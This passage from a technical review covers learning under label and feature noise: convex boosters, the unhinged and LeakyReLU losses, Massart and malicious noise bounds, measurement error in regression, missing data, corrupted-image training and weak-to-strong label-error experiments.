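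Their argument relies on the fact that losses such as the logistic loss are lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate. At a flip rate of 10%, the best prediction at each of the three points is a 90% chance of "positive", which still classifies the point correctly. To predict 90% everywhere, a linear classifier would need a score of about 2.2 at all three points. The large-margin example fixes the first weight at 2.2, and the other points then score far too low unless γ is close to 1. A decision tree can instead give each point its own probability. Mansour and colleagues built ModaBoost, a booster that uses the same convex losses and can learn several types of model. On the three-point data, it finds the best possible predictor at any noise level when it learns decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules, but it can fail when it learns linear classifiers.

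The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), argues that neither the loss nor the algorithm is at fault. The earlier version warned that blaming the model alone would also go too far. That caution seems right, because efficient algorithms with a different objective do learn linear classifiers when labels are flipped at random. A richer model is not a general solution either. ModaBoost trained on every point in the problem, so the experiment did not test how it generalises. A flexible model can also, like the radar program with two cut-offs, reproduce systematic errors that a simpler one would have ignored.

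### A robust loss that fails on clean data

In 2015 van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a convex loss that avoids the problem with random flips. Their "unhinged" loss is φ(z) = 1 − z, which becomes negative for confident correct predictions. With a flip rate of η, its average is

(1 − η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2η)z.

Random flips change only the slope of the loss, so if the length of the weight vector is capped, the loss has the same minimiser on noisy and clean data and is in this sense fully robust to the flips.

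The minimiser may still be a poor classifier. It points in the direction of the average of yx, the label times the features, so a few examples far from the boundary can outweigh many close to it. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example with only positive labels. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). The weights (1, 0) again classify every point correctly. With γ = 0.05, minimising the unhinged loss gives a direction of about (0.29, 0.20), and the third point scores −0.006. The classifier is therefore wrong on half of the data, whether the labels are clean or noisy.

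Robustness here means only that noise does not make the result worse. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. Their example is a worst case, but it shows that a proof of robustness must be paired with a separate proof that the method learns well without noise.

### Massart noise and algorithms tuned to one flip rate

Under Massart noise, each label's flip rate is at most η, which is below one half, so every label is at least as likely to be correct as with random flips at rate η. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) explains that this improvement can still break an algorithm that works for random flips. Such algorithms rely on the exact flip rate, and cleaner labels in one region change the balance between examples.

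The LeakyReLU loss is a good example. It charges (1 − λ)|w·x| when the classifier disagrees with the label and gives a credit of λ|w·x| when it agrees. At a point x, the average is

ℓ(w, x) = [P(sign(w·x) ≠ ỹ | x) − λ] × |w·x|.

When labels are flipped at random at rate λ, correct predictions have an average loss of zero and wrong predictions have a positive average loss, so the loss can be used to identify the correct classifier.

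Suppose that all examples are truly positive, with a quarter at A = (1, 0) and three quarters at B = (−0.2, 0.15). The weights (0.4, 0.9) classify both correctly. If 40% of all labels flip and λ = 0.4, any weights that misclassify A or B have a positive loss. If every label at A is then corrected, each unit of score at A lowers the loss there by 0.4, which is enough to outweigh the loss from misclassifying B. Among weight vectors of length 1, the one with the lowest loss is about (0.95, 0.31), which misclassifies every example at B. Correcting the labels at A therefore lowers the dataset's error rate from 40% to 30% but raises the classifier's risk from zero to 75%.

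Chen and colleagues fix this by changing which examples count. They describe learning as a game in which one player chooses the weights w and an opponent chooses how much each region of the data matters:

min over w, max over c, of the average of c(x) ℓ(w, x).

Here c(x) is never negative and averages 1. If λ is slightly above η, the correct classifier has a negative loss however the opponent reweights the data, because no flip rate exceeds λ. A classifier that has a positive loss under some reweighting is therefore not the correct one. In the example, the opponent can put all the weight on B, where the faulty classifier has a loss of about +0.03.

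An opponent free to choose any reweighting could pick a region so rare that no sample contains it. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only slabs, which are the examples within some distance of the current boundary. Their algorithm for data with a gap around the correct boundary, FilterTron, repeats three steps:

1. It measures how often the current classifier disagrees with a separate set of noisy labels, and stops if the rate is below η + ε/2.
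2. Otherwise, it finds the slab with the highest loss among those that contain enough of the data.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that slab.

The proof that this works has two parts. First, if a classifier disagrees with more than λ + 2ε of the labels, its loss is zero or more on at least one slab where the correct classifier's loss is clearly negative. Second, because the loss is convex, a step that reduces it also moves the weights towards the correct ones, and a standard result on gradient descent limits how many such steps are possible. In the example, the faulty classifier disagrees with 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of the labels, so FilterTron continues. The slab nearest the boundary contains only B, and the next step turns the weights towards B.

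FilterTron returns a single linear classifier whose error on noisy labels is at most η + ε. The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues had the same error bound but divided the space into many regions, each with its own rule. In the general case without a gap, a related algorithm by Chen and colleagues reduces the number of examples needed from order 1/ε⁵ to order 1/ε³. They tested the approach on census data with error rates that differed between demographic groups.

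### What the Massart bound leaves open

The bound η + ε is much stronger for some patterns of noise than for others. Write OPT for the average flip rate, which is also the rate at which the correct classifier disagrees with the noisy labels. Each mistake adds at least 1 − 2η to a classifier's expected disagreement, so a classifier that meets the bound has a risk on clean labels of

R(h) ≤ (η − OPT + ε) / (1 − 2η).

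For random flips, OPT equals η, and the risk approaches zero as ε does. As more labels become clean, OPT falls and the bound gets weaker. If A and B in the example were equally common, a classifier that got every B wrong would disagree with only 30% of the noisy labels, so it would meet the 40% bound while misclassifying half of the examples.

A learner with unlimited time can reach error OPT + ε on the noisy labels. Lower bounds suggest that efficient algorithms cannot, at least if they have to work for every distribution of the features. These bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Each query instead returns the average of a chosen function of the features and label, correct up to a fixed tolerance. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) states that this model covers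 almost every known learning algorithm with a non-trivial guarantee. The main exceptions use Gaussian elimination, a method for solving systems of equations exactly.

Chen and colleagues proved the first such lower bound, which ruled out efficient algorithms that reach OPT plus a vanishing error. This left open a constant multiple of OPT, which Diakonikolas and Kane ruled out by showing that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error much below a constant fraction of η, even when OPT is close to zero. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised the limit to η, which matches what FilterTron achieves. Their result holds even if each flip rate is either 0 or η and nearly all are 0.

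The hard case of Nasser and Tiegel hides the useful information in one unknown direction. A share 1 − η of the labels is positive, so a classifier that always predicts "positive" has an error of η. The features of both positive and negative examples look like standard Gaussian noise in every other direction, and even in the hidden one their mean, variance and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. An algorithm that can query only approximate averages over the data therefore needs an enormous number of queries or extremely precise answers to find the direction and improve on the constant classifier. The correct rule is a polynomial in the original features, which becomes a linear classifier when each product of features is treated as a separate feature.

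The problem becomes easy again when almost all the labels are correct. If OPT is of order (log d)/d or less, an algorithm can find a large enough set of examples with no flipped labels and learn from it as if there were no noise.

Random flips do not create this difficulty for statistical-query algorithms. In the 1990s Michael Kearns showed how to convert any such algorithm for clean data into one that tolerates random flips. The conversion fails under Massart noise because the average of the label times any function g of the features becomes the average of

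f(x) g(x) (1 − 2η(x)),

where f(x) is the correct label as ±1. An unknown factor of 1 − 2η(x) thus multiplies the contribution of each example. With a known constant flip rate, the algorithm could simply divide by it.

Many hardness results in computer science rest on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed the machine-checked proof that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The lower bounds for Massart noise still hold because they do not use the hypothesis. They are unconditional within the statistical-query model, but they leave open whether an efficient algorithm of a different type could do better.

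The limits are tighter when flip rates may reach one half or when an adversary chooses which labels to change. Nasser and Tiegel's result means that when η = 1/2, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can beat random guessing, even if only a vanishing share of labels is random. They prove almost the same limit for Tsybakov noise, although a learner with unlimited time needs only a moderate number of examples. For adversarial label errors, Amit Daniely proved in 2016 that no efficient algorithm of any type can reliably learn linear classifiers better than chance, assuming that certain problems are hard on typical inputs. The October refutation does not contradict this assumption, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than every polynomial. Daniely also proved a statistical-query version that does not need the assumption.

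### Features with a known distribution

The lower bounds near η depend on unusual distributions of the features. If the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution and η is below one half, efficient algorithms can reach OPT + ε for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Such a boundary makes the two classes equally common.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) dropped these two conditions in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*. If the rarer class makes up a share γ of the data, their algorithm needs about d^(O(log 1/γ)) examples, multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε. Each halving of γ adds a constant to the exponent of d. The algorithm remains efficient when the rarer class has a fixed share, such as 10%, but the number of examples grows quickly for very rare classes. A lower bound for statistical-query algorithms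 has the same form, so this growth is probably unavoidable for them. The guarantee would not apply if one removed the imbalance by adding a constant feature to move the boundary to the origin, because the features would no longer be Gaussian.

Flip rates of exactly one half also increase the number of examples needed. They may occur in practice, since annotators sometimes guess on hard examples. Earlier algorithms tried to recover the correct weights, which is impossible if labels near the boundary carry too little information. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead look for any classifier with low error. Their method needs about d^(O(log 1/ε)) examples even with balanced classes, and a lower bound again has the same form.

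A user has to know that the features are Gaussian before relying on these results. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) therefore adds data checks to the learning algorithm.

Ordinary convex losses can be robust to adversarial label flips when the data are favourable. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) studies the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), which support vector machines use. Talwar assumes that the examples have length at most 1, that each class is spread fairly evenly in all directions, and that a gap of at least a constant times 1/√d separates the classes. Under these assumptions, an adversary can flip a constant fraction of the labels with almost no effect on the classifier.

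This works because feature vectors with many entries usually point in very different directions. To move the boundary, the flipped examples must push it the same way, but with d features their combined push in any one direction is only about 1/√d of what it would be if they were aligned. In Long and Servedio's three-point dataset, by contrast, all copies of the large-margin example push in the same direction. An adversary who can replace features as well as labels can create this alignment. Against such an adversary, Talwar's guarantee covers only a share of errors proportional to the width of the gap.

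### Malicious noise and the Kearns–Li limit

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the limit of ε/(1 + ε) for malicious noise, where an adversary controls both the features and the label of each example with probability η. Diochnos presents the proof with two possible inputs, v with probability ε and u otherwise. Two candidate rules agree on u and disagree on v, so a classifier that is wrong on v has a risk of ε.

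The adversary replaces every example it controls with v and the wrong label. The learner then sees v with the correct label with probability (1 − η)ε, and v with the wrong label with probability η. The two are equally common when

(1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this noise rate, the data look the same whichever rule is correct. A learner that chooses the right answer under one rule must choose the wrong one under the other, so it cannot guarantee a risk below ε, however much data it has. At a higher noise rate, the adversary can leave the surplus examples unchanged and use the same strategy.

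Suppose the target risk is 5% and an adversary controls 50 of 1,050 examples. The 1,000 honest examples contain 950 copies of u and 50 of v. The adversary adds 50 copies of v with the opposite label, so the learner cannot tell which copies of v are honest. This limit applies to every algorithm, regardless of running time, and does not depend on any assumption about computation.

The argument assumes that the classifier gives a fixed answer for each input. A classifier that tosses a coin at v has a risk of ε/2 under either rule. Randomizing in this way lets the method that Blanc published in April 2026 halve η/(1 − η), the best error possible with fixed answers.

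Blanc's algorithm considers every subset of the right size that some classifier in the set fits perfectly, since any of these might be the uncorrupted data. It then searches for one randomised classifier that does well on all these subsets, without identifying the corrupted examples. In the two-point example, either half of the copies of v could be uncorrupted, and a coin toss is right half the time in both cases. Blanc shows that a suitable classifier always exists and can be a random mixture of majority votes, each among at most seven of the original classifiers. A mixture of the original classifiers alone is not always enough.

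Finding this mixture takes a number of ERM runs proportional to 1/ε. For linear classifiers, however, efficient ERM on arbitrary noisy labels would contradict Daniely's hardness result, so Blanc's optimal error is probably achievable in principle but not efficiently.

### Malicious and nasty noise compared

A nasty adversary, unlike a malicious one, also chooses which examples to corrupt. This choice makes little difference when the learner has no time limit, since ERM keeps the error to a constant multiple of η in both cases. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* whether it also makes little difference for efficient algorithms.

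If an algorithm has to work for every distribution of the features, the answer is essentially yes. Any efficient learner with an error of τ under malicious noise at rate η can be turned into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of about

τ(1 − η) + η.

For fixed answers, the best possible τ is η/(1 − η), which gives an error of 2η. For randomised answers, τ is half as large, which gives an error of 1.5η. Both match the best possible errors for nasty noise, so Blanc concluded in April that the conversion cannot be improved in general.

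Kearns and Li had shown how to adapt any efficient algorithm that learns from m clean examples so that it tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. The conversion extends this result to nasty noise. For the proof, Blanc and colleagues also had to develop a more careful procedure for selecting a classifier. To make success more likely, a learner normally trains several classifiers and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of examples, but a nasty adversary can see that set too and may corrupt it to favour a bad classifier.

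The answer changes if the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution. For any number r, however large, Blanc and colleagues construct a learning problem on uniformly distributed features. An efficient algorithm learns it to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

The algorithm for malicious noise uses contradictions in the data. If the same input appears with both labels, the adversary must have produced at least one of the two examples, which reveals something about its strategy. Blanc and colleagues also studied algorithms that ignore such pairs, as many standard methods do. If one of these tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient algorithm exists for nasty noise at every rate below η/2, with nearly the same error. The large gap is therefore limited to algorithms that use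 contradictions, and Blanc and colleagues showed it on an artificial problem built from cryptographic functions.

The gap depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reliably invert. Most of modern cryptography also depends on this assumption. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove it, because inverting a function could take less than exponential time but still more than polynomial time. A proof that P equals NP would disprove it, but that question is still open. The equivalence for unknown distributions does not depend on any unproved assumption.

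## Proofs and experiments on errors in the features

Unlike a wrong label, a wrong feature changes an example's position in feature space, and the same measurement error may recur when the model is in use. Learning with feature errors can therefore have either of two goals. A scientist studying how a disease depends on blood pressure needs a rule for the true blood pressure, which the training data don't contain, whereas a clinic that will keep using the same imprecise cuffs needs a rule that works on their readings.

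The two goals can call for different models. Suppose that a feature x has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outcome is y = x + e, where e is independent noise of variance 1. The true slope is 1. The instrument records w = x + u, where u is an independent error of variance 0.25. Fitting a line to the recorded data by least squares gives the slope

cov(w, y) / var(w) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8,

however large the sample is. Each slope has the lower mean squared error on one kind of test data:

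| Slope | Tested on true values x | Tested on readings w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.20 |

Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, compared label and feature errors by treating both as random maps applied to clean data. They proved that label errors are equivalent to a change in the loss, while feature errors also change the set of classifiers. In the radar example, a cut-off at 50 classifies an echo as "buoy" if its recorded strength is below 50 and as "vessel" if it is above. If the readings fluctuate, an echo with a true strength of 49 is sometimes recorded above 50, so the probability of the answer "vessel" rises gradually with the true strength instead of jumping at 50. The same happens with any other cut-off on the readings, so none is equivalent to a sharp cut-off on the true strengths.

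### Attribute noise

Theorists have mostly studied the first goal. In the attribute-noise model, which George Shackelford and Dennis Volper introduced in 1988, random noise flips some of each example's yes-or-no features, but the labels are always correct. The learner must find a rule whose risk on the true features is below ε. In *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) point out that this is much harder than predicting labels from features with the same noise, a task that a suitable label-noise model can describe.

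Shackelford and Volper showed how to efficiently learn conjunctions, which are rules of the form "all of these features are present", when every feature flips at the same known rate. Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, showed that the learner does not need to know the rate, as long as it is below one half. Their algorithm does more than count disagreements with the data. According to Cheraghchi and colleagues, trying every conjunction of at most k features and keeping the one with the fewest disagreements works only up to a flip rate of ε/(2k), where ε is the target risk. For five features and a target risk of 5%, that limit is 0.5%.

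If each feature has its own unknown noise rate, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below ε once the rates exceed 2ε. Goldman and Sloan call such noise nearly as harmful as malicious noise, which alters features and labels together.

For example, suppose a lamp is wired to one of two switches, and each switch has its own sensor. A logbook records the sensor readings and whether the lamp is on, and the lamp entries are always correct. Each switch is on half the time, and the two are in the same position 90% of the time. In one building, switch 1 controls the lamp and has a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, while the sensor on switch 2 is always right. In another building, switch 2 controls the lamp and has the faulty sensor. In both logbooks, each reading matches the lamp 90% of the time, and the mismatches are independent of each other, so the learner cannot tell the buildings apart. Yet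 the correct rules for the two buildings give different answers whenever the switches are in different positions, which is 10% of the time. Any fixed rule is then wrong in one of the buildings, so its risks in the two buildings add up to at least 10%, and at least one of them is 5% or more.

The ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to predict the lamp from the same sensors, because following either sensor is right 90% of the time in both buildings and no rule does better. It also disappears if the learner knows the error rates, because a sensor known to be perfect that sometimes disagrees with the lamp must be on the wrong switch. In 1995 Scott Decatur and Rosario Gennaro gave efficient algorithms for learning conjunctions when each feature has its own known error rate.

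If the flip rates are unknown, the learner can return a short list of rules that includes an accurate one. For the lamp, the list would contain both switches. Cheraghchi and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that does this for conjunctions of a few features. It requires that the true features are independent and that every flip rate is below one half by a fixed margin. In a positive example, all features in the conjunction are truly present, so their readings vary only because of independent sensor errors. The algorithm keeps the features whose readings look independent among the positive examples, discards those that barely depend on the label, and lists small combinations of the rest. For majority votes, any adequate list is exponentially long.

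Even knowing the noise rates may not be enough. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001) showed in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* that when the features are independent fair coin tosses, noisy features with correct labels have the same distribution as correct features with labels computed from a noisy copy of those features. Feature noise therefore acts like label noise that depends on the features, and labels are most often wrong where a small change in the features would change the correct label.

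For a conjunction of five features, most examples are at least two changes away from a different answer. But a parity rule depends on whether an odd number of certain features is present, so its answer changes whenever one of those features flips. With 50 relevant features and a flip rate of 10%, the parity of the readings matches the label only 50.0007% of the time. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner, even one given the noise process, can find parity rules from a reasonable number of examples unless some exact pattern of flips is fairly common.

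The loss correction of van Rooyen and Williamson for known, reversible error processes also covers feature errors in principle. If a single feature flips at rate p, the correction has the same form as for random label flips, with the feature's two values in place of the two labels. But with d such features, the learner has to combine the losses at all 2^d possible feature vectors, and each feature contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 2p). For a rule that uses 50 features with a flip rate of 10%, these factors multiply to about 70,000, and sampling error can grow in the same proportion.

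### Measurement error in regression

In the regression example, the error did not depend on anything else. Now suppose the recorded feature is w = x + c·y, so the outcome affects the measurement. Epidemiologists call this differential error. According to *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019), it can arise when researchers collect a patient's history after the outcome, because people who have fallen ill may recall or report more than healthy people.

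Since y has variance 2 and its covariance with x is 1, the fitted slope is

(1 + 2c) / (1 + 2c + 2c²).

| Error in the recorded feature | Variance of the error | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| c ≈ −0.354 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| c = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c = −0.75 | 1.125 | −0.8 |

At c = −0.5, the recorded feature is (x − e)/2, which is uncorrelated with x + e, so a feature that matters seems to have no effect. At c = −0.75, the slope is −0.8, so the effect seems to run in the opposite direction. Applying that slope to true values of x gives a mean squared error of 4.24, compared with 2 when the feature is ignored.

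The standard correction, regression calibration, divides the fitted slope by the reliability ratio

λ = var(x) / (var(x) + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the error. For the independent error, λ is 0.8, and 0.8/0.8 recovers the true slope of 1. The correction assumes that the error is independent of the true value, the outcome and the other variables in the model. In logistic regression it is also only approximate. As *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures* explains, it then requires either a rare disease and a normally distributed exposure, or little remaining uncertainty about the true exposure given the measured one.

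The main study data do not contain σ², so *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* stresses that researchers need additional information. They often get it by measuring some people twice. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings has variance 2σ², here 0.5, which gives the correct ratio. But if both readings contain the same c·y, they agree perfectly, so the estimated σ² is zero, λ is 1, and the slope stays at −0.8. No positive ratio could correct the sign. For systematic errors, *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends measuring some participants with a separate reference instrument, and warns that this instrument may also be imperfect.

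Dividing by the ratio can also make a correct slope wrong. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes Berkson error, in which the true value varies around the recorded one. This happens when researchers assign everyone in a group the group's average exposure. The fitted slope in a linear model is already correct in this case, and dividing it by 0.8 would raise it to 1.25 times the correct value. A single ratio also fails when the error differs between groups of people, as it does with pulse oximeters.

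If the goal is prediction, correcting the slope may be unnecessary. Luijken and colleagues simulated models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from one or two measured features, with 2,000 patients for training and another 2,000 for testing. They ran each of 432 scenarios 10,000 times. The results below are for a single feature with random error. Discrimination is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher risk than one without it. A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

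| Readings in testing | Discrimination in training | Discrimination in testing | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| As precise as in training | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Less precise | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| More precise | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

When the error was the same in training and testing, the predicted risks remained accurate. Using better instruments in testing improved the ranking of patients but made the predicted risks inaccurate. Differential error had a similar effect. When the training readings were less precise for patients with the outcome and the test readings were equally precise for everyone, discrimination rose from 0.655 to 0.707, but the calibration slope was 1.86.

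An ordinary test set misses this problem if researchers measured its features in the same way as the training data. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, consider models whose training and test data match each other but not the measurements in practice. They propose simulating the expected difference in measurement to infer how well the model would perform in practice. Differential error is especially likely to create such a mismatch, because an illness can affect what patients recall in the training data but not what they recall before it has happened, when the model is used to predict it.

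### Missing values

A missing value is a feature error that the learner can see. The statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines the gaps, and label-noise researchers later borrowed the terms. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, summarise the classification:

- Values are missing completely at random if the gaps are independent of the data.
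- They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on observed values.
- They are missing not at random in all other cases, for example when the missing value itself affects whether anyone records it.

Whether a method works depends on the mechanism. Consider again the regression of y on x, where x and e are normally distributed, y is always known, and x is sometimes missing. One common method drops the incomplete records. Another, imputation, fits a model of x given y to the complete records and fills each gap with a random draw from that model. Here the model is a straight line with normal errors.

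| Who has a recorded x | Mechanism | Slope from complete records | Slope after imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random subset | Completely at random | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone with above-average y, a tenth of the rest | At random | 0.73 | 1 |
| Everyone with above-average x, a tenth of the rest | Not at random | 1 | 1.16 |

In the second row, the people with a low x who have complete records mostly have a high noise e, which flattens the line. Imputation works because people with the same y have the same distribution of x whether or not anyone recorded it. Giving each complete record with a below-average y ten times the weight would also recover the slope of 1.

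In the third row, imputation fails because the missing values are lower than the recorded ones at the same y. Dropping records still gives the right slope, since the selection does not affect e at any given x, but it gives an average x of 0.65 instead of 0. If the gaps depend on both x and y, both methods can give the wrong slope. It is impossible to tell from the recorded data alone which mechanism caused the gaps.

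Values missing at prediction time are a separate difficulty, because a model that is predicting y for a new patient cannot use y to fill in a missing x.

### Deleted and replaced values

Adversarial changes to features have been difficult to handle even for simple rules. In *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning*, Sloan (1992) withdrew an earlier efficient algorithm for malicious attribute noise and left open whether any such algorithm exists.

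Diakonikolas and colleagues worked out the best possible accuracy for linear regression when an adversary inspects the whole dataset and can delete each feature's values in up to a share η of the records. This is an extreme case of values missing not at random. In a second version, the adversary instead replaces those values with arbitrary numbers, and the learner does not know which values are false. In both versions, the adversary can also tamper with a share η of the outcomes. The d features are independent and normally distributed, β is the vector of true coefficients, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome.

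They compared three efficient methods, all of which tolerate replaced values:

| Method | Error in the estimate of β, up to a constant | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a record with any false value as wholly corrupted, and use an existing robust method | ηdσ | ηd < 0.49 |
| Estimate each coefficient separately from a robust average of y times the feature | η√d × √(‖β‖² + σ²) | η < 0.24 |
| Always answer zero | ‖β‖ | none |

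They proved that, across almost the whole range of η, σ and ‖β‖, no method improves on the best of these three by more than a constant factor. The lower bounds hold even when the adversary can only delete values and leaves every outcome unchanged, so knowing which values are corrupted gives no general advantage.

The proof uses two opposite coefficient vectors, v and −v. For a given outcome y, the features are on average slightly higher under one vector than the other. This difference is spread over all d features, so it is tiny for each one. The adversary can pair records from the two cases so that they match in most features, then delete the values that still differ. Deleting about 1/√d of each feature's values is enough to make the remaining data look the same in both cases.

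Robust regression normally becomes impossible only when half of the records are corrupted. Here the threshold applies to the corrupted share of each feature's values, and it is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, the theorem rules out any substantial improvement on always predicting zero once the adversary can delete 7% of each feature's values. A small share per feature can affect many records; with 100 features and η = 1%, the adversary can damage one value in every record.

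This also undermines a standard method of refining an estimate, which is to subtract the current prediction from each outcome and fit the remainder. One false feature value is enough to make a record's prediction wrong, so a single round can raise the share of damaged outcomes from η to ηd.

These bounds are for the worst pattern of damage and omit constant factors. If values are missing completely at random, a learner with enough data can drop every incomplete record and estimate β to any desired accuracy.

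### Neural networks trained on corrupted images

Neural networks can learn well despite many random feature errors. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. They replaced each pixel in the training images with a random shade of grey with probability p and left the labels correct. At p = 75%, people can barely recognise the training images, but the networks correctly classified 80% to 90% of the clean test images of digits and 70% to 80% of those in the other two datasets. Accuracy did not fall to 10%, the rate expected from guessing, until p approached 100%.

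Their explanation is that under heavy corruption, a network compares a new image with the average training image of each class. It chooses the class i with the highest value of

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ (x̄ₖⁱ − x̄ₖ),

where xₖ is pixel k of the new image, x̄ₖⁱ is that pixel's average in the clean images of class i, and x̄ₖ is its average over all classes. The network never sees the clean images, but independent errors largely cancel when it combines many corrupted ones. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the rule for very wide networks, and it closely matched the outputs of real networks with 2,048 units per layer when p was above roughly 90%. The strength of the signal relative to the noise grows with

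(1 − p)² × d × (number of images per class).

Raising p from 90% to 95% therefore takes four times as many images to compensate.

The networks also did best on corrupted test images when the training images had about the same level of corruption. Each network, however, classified clean test images more accurately than corrupted ones. Luijken and colleagues likewise found that more precise readings improve a model's ranking of patients, although the clinical simulations also showed that the predicted risks become inaccurate.

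Tahmassebpur and colleagues caution that their results do not mean networks are robust to arbitrary corruption. Accuracy depends on how well average images separate the classes, and the theory assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every pixel and image. If the replacement pixels were brighter in one class than in the others, averaging would not remove the difference. At p = 90%, the average training image of a class is 10% true image and 90% replacement, so the network might learn the brightness of the errors instead of the shape of the digits.

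*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses corrupted images for a different purpose, to generate label errors that are plausible for each image. A learner can then train on these labels with either the clean or the corrupted images. When a wrong label remained plausible for a corrupted image, networks fitted it as easily as a correct one. This undermines popular methods that look for label errors among hard-to-fit examples.

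## Experiments that vary the pattern of label errors at a fixed rate

Many of the proofs use data built to make a learner fail. To find out how much the pattern of errors matters with ordinary data, researchers make several copies of a dataset whose labels they trust. They corrupt the same number of labels in each copy but choose them differently, for example at random in one and among the hardest examples in another. They train the same model on each copy and test it on examples with clean labels. The copies differ only in the pattern of errors, so if accuracy differs by more than it usually does between training runs, the pattern is the cause.

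These experiments cannot show whether real labels contain the same kind of errors, because the researcher chooses the pattern. A pattern that is easy to program, such as flipping the labels of the longest texts, may be rare in practice.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In December 2023, a team at OpenAI ran a series of these experiments on language models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this situation, they trained a small model (the teacher) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on the results. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are long out of date. The students usually did better than their teachers. The team measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered:

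PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues examine how much this depends on the kind of mistakes teachers make. They begin with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal features of a language model whose weights stay fixed. They extracted these features for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each teacher could use only the first k features, while the students could use all of them, so a student could copy its teacher exactly by giving the other features zero weight. The teachers learned from 10,000 questions and then labelled 13,000 others for the students.

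The students barely improved on their teachers. On test questions, they agreed with their teachers much more often than the teachers were right, so they had learned the teachers' mistakes. Agreement was slightly below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

In a second version, the team flipped correct labels at random until they were as accurate as a teacher's labels. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. A third version combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the answers from the teacher with 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's accuracy before the flips, so the student had removed the random errors and kept the teacher's own. The ranking argument for random flips predicts this result, because the teacher's answers take the place of the correct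 labels and a student that copies the teacher has the lowest expected disagreement with the flipped labels.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole models on six sets of labels, all with the error rate of a weak model:

| Pattern | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak teacher | Those that a smaller model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | Those of the longest texts |
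| Shortest prompts | Those of the shortest texts |
| Unconfident | Those on which the ceiling model is least sure |
| Confidently correct | Those that the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

The PGR varied widely between the six patterns, and so did the course of training. When the errors came from a weak teacher, students often generalised well at first and later began to reproduce them. This happened much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

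The last experiment made the teacher trivially easy to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that revealed the teacher's answer and asked the student for its own. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A modified loss that rewards the student for confident predictions had reached a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it reached only 0.046 here.

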